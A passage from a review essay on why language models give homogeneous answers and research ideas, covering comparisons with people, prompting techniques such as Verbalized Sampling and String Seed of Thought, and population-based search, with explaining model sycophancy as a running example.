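Neither paper compares these answers with what people would have written. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and if most people would also choose it, the models are reproducing a human habit. A safety researcher would gain nothing by replacing the model with a group of colleagues if they blamed human raters for sycophancy as often as the model does, but would gain a great deal if they named six mechanisms. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them as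 a baseline.

### Comparisons with people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes a human comparison and uses single-word answers, so the argument about embeddings doesn't apply. Each of 105 models named one member of each of 95 categories and also picked any English word, answering every prompt eight times. The models chose "oak" for 95% of the trees and "hammer" for 95% of the tools. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

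For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first example that people gave. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also gave each model one vote, to match the one answer from each person. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

The procedures differ in ways that could affect the size of this gap. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and the psychologists had asked them to list as many examples as they could. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, and models' answers are most concentrated in categories like these. People can also be more predictable than models. Two-thirds of them named the United States as a country, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Still,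 a difference of 2.2 to 8.9 is large, and a less uniform group of people would probably have widened it.

The preference for common answers seems to begin before post-training. In checkpoints from three training pipelines, Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning caused the biggest shift towards the answers most models give, which fits the Olmo 3 results. But base models already gave the most common answer the highest probability among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

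Naming a tree is a long way from explaining a model's behaviour. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, come somewhat closer by asking whether varied answers reflect different ways of thinking. In one of their tasks, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with a word. Suppose one person's two choices differ as much as two strangers' choices do. Everyone may then share the same loose set of associations, and the variety is only noise. If strangers differ more than a person differs from herself, the group contains people with different associations. The score for each word is the average over participants of

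|ΔE(internal) − ΔE(population)| / √2,

where ΔE is the perceived difference between two colours, "internal" refers to one participant's two choices and "population" to choices by different participants.

People scored 15.8 on average over 199 words. Murthy and colleagues simulated groups of 150 participants with ten small models, using higher temperatures or prompts that described a different person each time, and no model scored close to the human average. In a second task, participants judged whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group holds more than one concept of the same word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell well below both figures, and the few that reached a human level had not had preference training.

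Preference training lowered the colour score by about half a point. The human score was 15.8, so this training probably explains only a little of the gap between models and people. All ten models are now old and had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. It is still useful to distinguish varied answers from different points of view. Sampling a model repeatedly resembles asking one person the same question many times, so the answers can vary without containing a second point of view.

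A model that repeats common answers may still be able to produce rare alternatives. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for them by generating 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, in 15 poetic forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Among rhymes within two lines of each other, the most common 1% of pairs, roughly 100 to 200 per model, made up 31% to 50% of all uses. Yet even the least varied model produced 9,817 different pairs, and the most varied produced 20,077.

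In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the most common 1% of rhyme pairs supplied only 12% of uses. That figure is hard to compare with the others because most rhymes in a small collection occur only once or twice, which by itself lowers the share of the most common ones. The evidence that models can produce many more rhymes than they usually use is stronger, but it came from 70,680 different prompts, with one poem per model for each. It therefore doesn't show that asking for the same poem 70,000 times would produce the same range. Some of the rare words were also faulty, such as "dimened" and "unrelentless", and Matthews and Hamilton make no claim about the quality of the poems.

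### What kinds of research idea models propose

Research proposals are closer to what a safety researcher wants from a model. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 proposals in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They used five models and five ways of running them. The simplest was a single request, and the other four were agent frameworks, in which a model can search the literature, criticise its own drafts or rank competing proposals. They started each run with five related papers and asked for novel ideas.

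The proposals within an area were more alike than human papers from the same area, with an average embedding distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599 for the papers. This was true in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Combining sources increased the average distance only slightly, to 0.570 between proposals from different models and 0.572 between proposals from different frameworks, both still below the human figure.

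A gap of 7.5% is modest, and average embedding distance is the measure Su and colleagues advise against. The comparison also favours people, because about 19 AI proposals came from each set of five papers, whereas the human researchers had each chosen their own reading. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap.

Tang and Yang found a larger difference in how far ideas were from their starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for AI proposals and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. Some of the extra distance may reflect a loose connection rather than a bolder idea, because a paper can cite another for a minor reason, such as a standard method, and be about something else.

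A separate analysis split each proposal into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of proposals had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Given five papers on whether human raters cause sycophancy, an agent like this would probably suggest another way to test or reduce the raters' influence rather than ask whether the model gives too much weight to its context. It is hard to say whether 10.5% is unusually low without the same figure for papers written by humans.

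Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, give models and people a more similar starting point. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science, they identified four to eight earlier works that its idea probably built on. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model to propose an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas into seven categories of motivation (why the work is needed) and seven of method.

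The models strongly preferred ideas that connect existing work. A "bridge" motivation is that separate literatures or methods should be connected, and a "synthesis" method combines existing approaches. The effective numbers in the table are derived from the entropies that Chen and colleagues report, and can be at most 7.

| | Human ideas | Ideas from nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge motivations | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
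| Synthesis methods | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of methods | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a single sentence and looked at the main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of ideas from two of the models and 2.4% of human ideas. "Replace" accounted for 0.9% of those models' ideas and 9.1% of human ideas, and "decouple" for 0.2% and 2.3%. "Decouple" matters most for explaining model failures because it covers work that separates two mechanisms that usually occur together. One such proposal was the experiment that varied only who made a false claim, which separated approval-seeking from over-weighting context.

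Extra reasoning made the preference stronger. When the models reasoned before answering, Qwen3-8B's share of bridge motivations rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Parikh found a similar effect with single words, where 22 of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't bring the two models' ideas closer to the human ones either.

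The task itself may have encouraged bridging, because the prompt showed a model several papers and told it to look for gaps across them, which is close to asking for a connection. Chen and colleagues report that alternative wordings gave the same result, but those prompts still presented a small group of papers together. Human authors had no such list. The researchers inferred each human paper's likely sources from the finished text, which could make the idea look more independent of those sources than it was. These objections might explain part of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of a fourfold difference in bridge motivations across nine models from five families.

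In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models arrive at the ideas that researchers go on to pursue. Agents based on six models could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from January to August 2026. For each paper, a judge model checked whether any of the five most similar proposals had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The score gave more weight to agreement that is rare among human papers.

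Human papers matched each other only 10.5% to 13.9% of the time on this score, and the models averaged about 18% of that level. Writing more proposals helped little. Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets 4 to 17 times, from 300 proposals to the number of human papers, and the scores rose slowly before levelling off. Assigning a topic to each agent made the proposals more varied but not much closer to the human papers.

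Part of the shortfall arose because people writing in 2026 could read each other's new work and react to new models and benchmarks, while the agents could search nothing after 2025. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models recognise the right problems but fail to find the approaches. Of the two models for which they give detailed figures, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly fits this account. It fell further behind the human level on approaches and plans than on problems, whereas Llama 4 Scout stayed at about a third of the human level throughout.

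### Whether the missing ideas were any good

We can learn from counting answers that an idea is rare or absent, but not whether it would have been useful. The human papers in the last three studies are also a demanding standard, because their ideas survived months of work and usually peer review, while the models' proposals are closer to first drafts. People's first drafts might be narrower and worse than their publications.

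Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a fairer comparison. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each within ten days, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, including safety. They showed the model the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, but after they removed every idea with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to another, only about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

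The count of 200 is good evidence of heavy repetition, but only a rough estimate of how many distinct ideas there were. A filter that compares each new idea with all those already kept makes more mistakes as the collection grows. If two different ideas had a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.8, a new idea would have an 18% chance of wrongly matching at least one of 200 others, assuming the chances are independent. With a 1% chance per pair, that rises to 87%. The filter could also keep two descriptions of the same idea if their wording differed enough.

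An automatic ranker chose the best of the surviving ideas. Without knowing the source of each idea, 79 researchers reviewed these alongside the human ones and rated the AI ideas as more novel. A model can therefore repeat itself a great deal and still produce individual ideas that experts rate as novel.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings held up by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out an idea from one of the two sources. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. The table compares the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this work.

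| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost 1.0 to 2.0 points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. Their final scores were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged into one. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their early advantage. The study had only 43 projects and used a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do. For most measures, the scores before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly related, which is a reason to distrust ratings of untried ideas.

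Tang and Yang tried to estimate the value of AI proposals without running experiments, by averaging the citations of the 20 human papers closest to each proposal. AI proposals scored 0.387, against 0.492 for later human papers. However, when the method was applied to human papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citations. The overall AI score is also lower than the score for each of the five frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with it being a simple average of them. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that AI ideas are worse.

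Zhong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other group. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. AI proposals with no counterpart scored 46.6 for expected success, against 54.2 for those with one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

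That reading may be right on average, but the evidence for it is weak. The two groups of AI proposals contained 48 documents each and had almost the same overall ratings, 37.9 and 39.2. The reviewers also labelled AI proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, so a low opinion of such work could have affected their scores. Resemblance to human research is also a poor guide to quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings.

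In the same review, papers with no AI counterpart scored 49.0 overall and 72.4 for expected success, compared with 50.0 and 69.0 for papers that an AI proposal had matched. Reviewers therefore saw little difference in quality between the human ideas that the models matched and those they missed, which suggests that the few ideas a model tends to propose aren't the only ones worth having. All of these were real papers, so the result can't show how many poor ideas the models also avoided.

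Automatic judges are not yet reliable at finding the good ideas among a model's rarer ones. The ranker that Si and colleagues used could pick the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71% of the time. But when one of the researchers chose 49 ideas by hand from the same pool of model-generated ideas, only 17 were among the ranker's choices. Jiang and colleagues found that judge models agree less with human ratings when people disagree about which answer is better. People may often disagree about unusual hypotheses, so a search that relies on such a judge could discard the ideas it was meant to find.

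## Experiments that change the prompt, the sampling or the model

Language models can produce more ideas than they usually do, so the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the largest test of this on research ideas. The researchers generated over 300,000 ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using keywords from the LiveIdeaBench benchmark. They ran each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At low and high effort, they also tried two prompting techniques, Verbalized Sampling and String Seed of Thought.

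### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling to get around the effects of typicality bias. It takes three steps:

1. Ask for several answers in one reply, usually five, each with a number for its probability.
2. Tell the model to sample the answers at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each answer has a probability below, say, 0.10.
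3. Repeat the request in fresh sessions until there are enough answers. Thirty poems take six requests.

The idea is that a post-trained model still gives the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. For "tell me a joke", that is a stock joke, but for a request for a distribution of jokes, it is a varied set, which should resemble what the model learned in pretraining. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution of US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas direct requests kept returning California and Texas.

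On poems, stories and jokes, the technique raised average embedding distance to 1.6–2.1 times the level for direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, which keeps the earlier answers in the model's context, while most of the improvement for poems and stories came from the rest of the prompt.

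*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities, had little benefit over asking for a plain list on simple questions with many valid answers. With a limit of 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 89.8% coverage when asked for all the answers and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. These questions test recall more than invention, so the result may not hold for hypotheses, but a plain list is clearly the right baseline for judging Verbalized Sampling.

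Asking for a list or using standard Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Variants of Verbalized Sampling in which the model reasons first, or continues over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Another language model scored quality.

### String Seed of Thought

Models are also bad at choosing at random. To address this, Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, prompt the model to write a random string and then work out its choice from that string.

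Suppose a model lists five possible mechanisms for sycophancy, numbered 0 to 4, and writes the string "k7Qx". The ASCII codes for those characters are 107, 55, 81 and 120, which add up to 363. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the model develops mechanism 3. A new session would write a different string and often select a different mechanism.

This works because biases in single characters shrink when the model adds the characters up. For M options, where M is a prime number and the characters are independent, Misaki and Akiba prove that the choice differs from a perfectly even one by at most

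(√(M−1)/2) × Π 2d(i),

apart from the sampling error that any finite number of draws has. Here d(i) is the total variation distance between an even spread and the remainders that character i gives: half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With five options and a distance of 0.3 for every character, the bound is 0.6 after one character and 0.006 after ten. Real strings have some dependence between characters, which a second theorem allows for if the model uses a suitable hash function in place of a plain sum.

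The researchers tested the technique with DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, using eight answers per question.

| | Distinct answers | Combined score for variety and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for a diverse answer | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Same, at temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased questions | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 5.92 |

String Seed of Thought gave the most distinct answers, but simply raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 did slightly better on the combined score. On a larger set of real user questions, String Seed of Thought was compared only with the first prompt. It raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25 and the combined score from 4.08 to 4.86.

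In its written reasoning, the model usually listed options and used the string to pick one, although on creative tasks it more often filled in the parts of a template. This suggests a limit for hypothesis generation, because a random pick gives each listed option a fair chance but can't select a mechanism that the model left out. The technique also needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and models below about 8 billion parameters often failed.

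### What reasoning and prompting did for research ideas

In the ICML study, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the average embedding distance between ideas for the same keyword by 13% to 36%. On the groups of keywords compared, Verbalized Sampling at low effort produced ideas at least as varied as high effort did, with 80% to 100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea. Judge models' ratings showed no detectable change in originality, feasibility or clarity from extra reasoning, and no loss of quality from Verbalized Sampling. Changing the prompt therefore looks like a much more efficient way to get varied ideas than increasing reasoning effort.

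It is harder to say how many additional ideas the rise of 13% to 36% represents. It could reflect a large change in content, since going from one mechanism in ten wordings to three evenly spread mechanisms raised average distance by only 10% in the invented sets of ten answers about sycophancy. It could also come mostly from phrasing. A quirk of one embedding model is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers report consistent findings across three embedding models and two judge models, which compared ideas in pairs over 1.5 million times. But the researchers leave open whether the differences are scientifically meaningful, and nobody tried the ideas out.

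They could also use nearest neighbours in embedding space to tell ideas produced by changing the effort from ideas produced by changing the prompt. Combining the two methods might therefore produce a wider range of ideas than either alone, unless the two sets differ only in writing style.

Other evidence on whether reasoning increases variety is mixed. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that models derived from the scientists' own preprints. They report that models without reasoning produced only a narrow set of similar ideas. But the extra bridging that Chen, Zhao and Cohan saw with reasoning reduced variety, and for Qwen3-8B the effective number of motivations fell from about 3.6 to 2.5.

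Both results can be right. Chen, Zhao and Cohan showed each model a group of related papers, while the ICML study started from a keyword. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunity to connect the papers it is shown. Two proposals can also be far apart in embedding space even if both connect separate literatures. A direct test would be to run the same models on both kinds of prompt and label the ideas by type.

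In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), adding papers to the prompt made ideas generated from the same set of papers 17% to 25% less varied, even with reasoning switched on. But different sets of papers led to different ideas, and generating repeatedly from one set did not recover that variation. A researcher who wants ideas grounded in the literature should probably give each session different papers.

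### Personas, fixation and stratified sampling

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) identifies two barriers to variety. The first is that models lack knowledge partitioning. Different people know different things, so they start in different places, while separate sessions with a model all draw on the same knowledge. The second barrier, which affects both people and models, is fixation, where early ideas constrain later ones.

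To separate partitioning from fixation, they asked 99 people and 99 participants simulated with GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They sorted every idea by industry context, psychological need and product form. They measured partitioning by the variety among participants' first ideas, which fixation could not yet have affected. A lower rate of reaching new categories over a participant's ten ideas indicated more fixation.

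| | Different combinations among 990 ideas | Categories in ten participants' first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.71 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o as famous fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 12.32 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 | 14.05 | 0.88 |

The ordinary personas, such as an award-winning ink chemist, brought the model up to the human level overall but made fixation worse. To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues told the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expand them. Without personas, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152 in groups of 83 participants. With ordinary personas, the number was 240, compared with 196 for people. A similar procedure did not improve people's results.

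The conditions ranked in the same order with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's ten first ideas covered only 4.22 categories, even fewer than GPT-4o's. Part of the gain from revising came from writing all ten ideas at once, since the combined method's advantage shrank when the model wrote them one by one.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure quality, so some of the 240 combinations may be useless products. Personas also suit this task unusually well, because different customers have different needs. If a model answers the sycophancy question as a nurse and then as a campaign volunteer, it may describe a patient and then a voter but attribute sycophancy to human raters both times. Personas with different theories of the problem, such as a specialist in rating data and a specialist in attention heads, seem more likely to change the proposed mechanism.

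*Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models* (Wong, 2026) describes SimpleStrat, which divides the possible answers into groups instead of using personas. The model first proposes properties that split the answers into roughly equal groups. For US states, one such property is whether the state lies east or west of the Mississippi. The model then estimates the share of answers in each group. Finally, the software picks a group at random according to those shares and adds it to the prompt, so some of the randomness comes from outside the model. This is stratified sampling, which pollsters use to make sure that a sample includes every region.

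When Wong asked GPT-4o 100 times to name one of the Great Lakes, at a temperature of 1.5, the model named Lake Huron only once and never named Lake Ontario. SimpleStrat spread the answers more evenly at every temperature tested. On questions with a known list of valid answers, it reduced precision, the share of answers that were correct, by about 10%. For plot outlines, SimpleStrat at a temperature of 0 produced as much variety, as measured by embeddings, as GPT-4o normally produces at a temperature of 1, but the quality checks on the outlines covered only format and spelling.

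For sycophancy, the model could divide hypotheses into causes that act during training and causes that act while a model is answering. About half the requests would then go to the side that repeated sampling underrepresented. The method depends on the model proposing a useful division, which is harder for an unexplained failure than for a map.

### Combining ideas that researchers rarely combine

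In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. The language model plays no part in choosing the starting point.

They broke 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". One model learned which atoms tend to occur together in a paper, which gives a coherence score. A second learned which atoms belong together in one researcher's work. It compares any new combination with the records of 39,791 authors and estimates whether some group of them is well placed to think of it. Each combination S then gets the score

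F(S) = (1 − β) z_C(S) + β z_U(S),

where z_C is standardized coherence, z_U is standardized unavailability to researchers, and β sets the balance. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the best 300 into proposals.

The resulting set was more varied than sets of atoms chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even when those models could see all their earlier choices. Its average human quality rating matched that of the strongest baseline. The Vendi Score used to measure variety depends on how many atoms two ideas share, so differences in phrasing don't affect it. Random combinations of atoms would also score well, so the result needs the quality ratings too.

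In another test, the researchers trained everything on pre-2025 data and checked which combinations appeared in 2025 papers. The top-ranked combinations, fewer than 1% of the total, included these 35.9 times as often as expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best result was 3.24 times chance. This is decent evidence that the scores detect workable ideas, but weaker evidence that researchers couldn't have come up with the ideas themselves, since they did propose the ones that counted as successes.

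The procedure has a less obvious drawback for explaining model failures. Every proposal must use all three atoms, so it produces combinations of existing methods. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that models already overproduce these. The procedure also has no obvious way to produce ideas that distinguish between two mechanisms. Supplying concepts from outside may still be useful without the scoring. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), giving a model sampled concepts before it solved maths problems raised the Vendi Score of its reasoning from 50.4 to about 63, whether the concept generator had 7 billion or 32 billion parameters.

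### Several models, and agents that discuss ideas

Asking several models instead of one seems to add little variety. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, found that models from different providers still converged on the same region of ideas. Tang and Yang likewise found that proposals were only slightly more varied when they came from different models. In the IDEAFix tests, simple instructions to think outside the box increased novelty more than elaborate creativity methods did, so a small change to the prompt may be a better first step than adding another model.

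Letting agents discuss their ideas can make those ideas less diverse. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen and others, 2026) for the finding that some patterns of interaction make agents converge too early. This is consistent with fixation, because when an agent reads another agent's proposal, the text enters its context and partly shapes everything it writes afterwards.

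Xu and colleagues' own system keeps idea generation separate and compares the results only at the end. For each of 95 AI researchers, a model writes several directions based on that person's work. The software then picks one direction per researcher, choosing at each step the candidate with the highest value of

fit − λ × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen).

Compared with picking each researcher's best-fitting direction, this lowered the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the fit score. A language model judged the fit, and no researcher pursued the directions. Still, the result suggests that agents can work separately and leave duplicates to be removed in a later step, with little loss of fit.

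### Can prompting undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that changing how people use a finished model is not enough to address diversity collapse. Jiang and colleagues had also called for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree because they found that low-effort rewordings of the prompt reliably raise measured diversity. These studies are less comparable than their conclusions suggest.

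| | Karouzos and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for comparison | The base model, before post-training | The same finished models with a plain prompt |
| Change at inference | Answering without written-out reasoning | Five rewordings of the request |
| Task | 15 tasks, including maths, code and stories | Metaphors on 12 topics |
| Sampling | 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 | 50 answers per model at a temperature of 1 |
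| Measures | Mainly embedding distance and Vendi Score | Embedding distance, two measures of how many directions the embeddings fill, and labelled ideas |

The two studies use overlapping measures but different baselines. Karouzos and colleagues asked whether a finished model can return to its base model's level of variety, while Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether it can improve on its own default. Their answers can both be right, and neither implies the other.

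The rewordings included asking for an unexpected domain, adopting the persona of a poet who avoids clichés, and working out what most models would say before choosing something else. Each of the five rewordings beat the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly, and the researchers did not assess quality. The dominant idea probably became less common, but it isn't clear what replaced it.

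An experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues comes closest to settling the dispute, because it includes both a base model and a prompting remedy. They measured the average embedding distance between poems from checkpoints of Tulu 3, a post-trained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The base model's poems scored 45.4%. After preference optimization, poems requested directly scored 10.8% and those requested with Verbalized Sampling scored about 30%, so the prompt recovered a little over half of the diversity that post-training had removed. This supports the claim that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference" if that means prompting does not restore all the diversity, but the claim is too strong if it means prompting achieves little. The experiment covers only one family of models and one kind of writing.

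Part of the narrowing may also depend on format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that a model's output is considerably constrained by the structural markers in chat templates, which show the model where each speaker's turn begins. They also found that raising the temperature does not remove the problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues called for changes to training without showing that any would work. *PRISM* (2026) offers some evidence that such changes can work. It trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand. In maths and code, this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning, while variety collapsed in models given ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike changing a prompt, this method is available only to people who can retrain a model.

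### Verbalized Sampling on the sycophancy question

A researcher could ask for five explanations of why a model agrees with a user's false claim, each with a probability below 0.10. A hypothetical reply might list an automated judge that rewards supportiveness, too much weight on claims in the context, a user profile placed before the question, fine-tuning examples in which the assistant rarely disagrees, and a tendency to continue a conversation in the tone it began. These explanations differ at the third level, mechanism. In the earlier example, repeated sampling gave the rater hypothesis eight times out of ten.

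The published prompt asks only for different responses, so five stories about five users that all give human raters as the cause would satisfy it. The researcher should therefore require a different cause in each answer. The limit of 0.10 may also exclude the rater hypothesis, which could well be correct, so it makes sense to run one batch without the limit. The stated probabilities describe how common an answer is and are weak evidence of whether the explanation is true.

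Reaching the fourth level requires a further instruction that each answer describe an experiment for which it predicts a different result from the other four. For example, if the developer removes the profile but leaves the false claim in place, the profile explanation predicts that agreement will fall, while the context explanation predicts little change.

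## How population-based search keeps a varied set of good candidates

Most prompting methods produce a batch of hypotheses without refining them, so vague hypotheses stay vague. Population-based search keeps many candidates, makes variants of them, scores the variants and selects among them, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The candidates improve, but they also become more alike unless the designer takes precautions.

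### The loop, and the language model's part in it

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, describe one round of the basic loop in four steps:

1. Choose parents from the current population.
2. Make variants, by changing one parent or combining several.
3. Score the variants.
4. Select which candidates go into the next population.

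The loop is much older than language models. In earlier systems that evolved programs, researchers had to define the allowed edits by hand for each problem. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, avoided this by having a language model write the variants (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). It takes two programs from its population, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and has the model write version 2. Showing the model two programs gave better results than showing it one, and showing it more than two added little. Like FunSearch, the later Google DeepMind system AlphaEvolve has two main parts, a model that mutates some of the better programs and an evaluator that scores the results (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

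The same step works for hypotheses. A researcher could give the model the rater explanation of sycophancy and ask for a new one that keeps the proposed experiment but changes the cause.

However, the model's habits carry over into the search, so a mechanism that it almost never proposes may not appear even after many rounds. Including a parent in the prompt can also make the model fixate on it. Some systems therefore occasionally start from scratch. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) requests an entirely new candidate 10% of the time and a variant the other 90%.

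### How selection removes variety

Suppose that in each round a candidate's share of the population is multiplied by a number proportional to exp(10 × score). Two hypotheses start out equally common, one with a score of 0.8 and the other with 0.7. After one round the better one is exp(1), or 2.7, times as common. After n rounds the ratio is

exp(10 × n × (0.8 − 0.7)) = exp(n),

which is about 148 to 1 after five rounds. The weaker hypothesis then makes up 0.7% of the population, so a population of 100 would contain less than one copy of it on average.

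Wang and colleagues use this selection-only case as a simple model of evolutionary search. The formula has the same form as the one for training with a KL penalty. Five rounds at this strength favour the better hypothesis as heavily as training with β = 0.02 would. A researcher could therefore start with a varied list from a good prompt and lose most of the variety within a few rounds. Adding new variants slows the loss, but variants of the dominant candidate often resemble it.

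A population can also lose variety when all its candidates score equally. Suppose ten candidates give one mechanism and ten give another, all with the same score, and the software fills each new population with 20 copies of candidates drawn at random from the old one. The average chance that two random draws give different mechanisms falls by a twentieth per round, so it halves about every 14 rounds. Eventually, only one mechanism remains, and chance determines which.

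Scores for untested hypotheses are also unreliable. A difference of 0.1 between two scores may reflect only the judge's taste, so selecting strongly for high scores could easily remove the correct explanation.

### Novelty search

The most radical remedy is to stop rewarding quality during the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, reward a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

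ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ(i)),

where μ(i) is the i-th nearest neighbour in the current population or in an archive of past candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. The archive stops the search from being rewarded repeatedly for returning to the same places.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots navigating a maze. The ordinary search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, several dead ends led towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing in new places, solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The ordinary search solved it in 3, and selecting parents at random solved it in 4.

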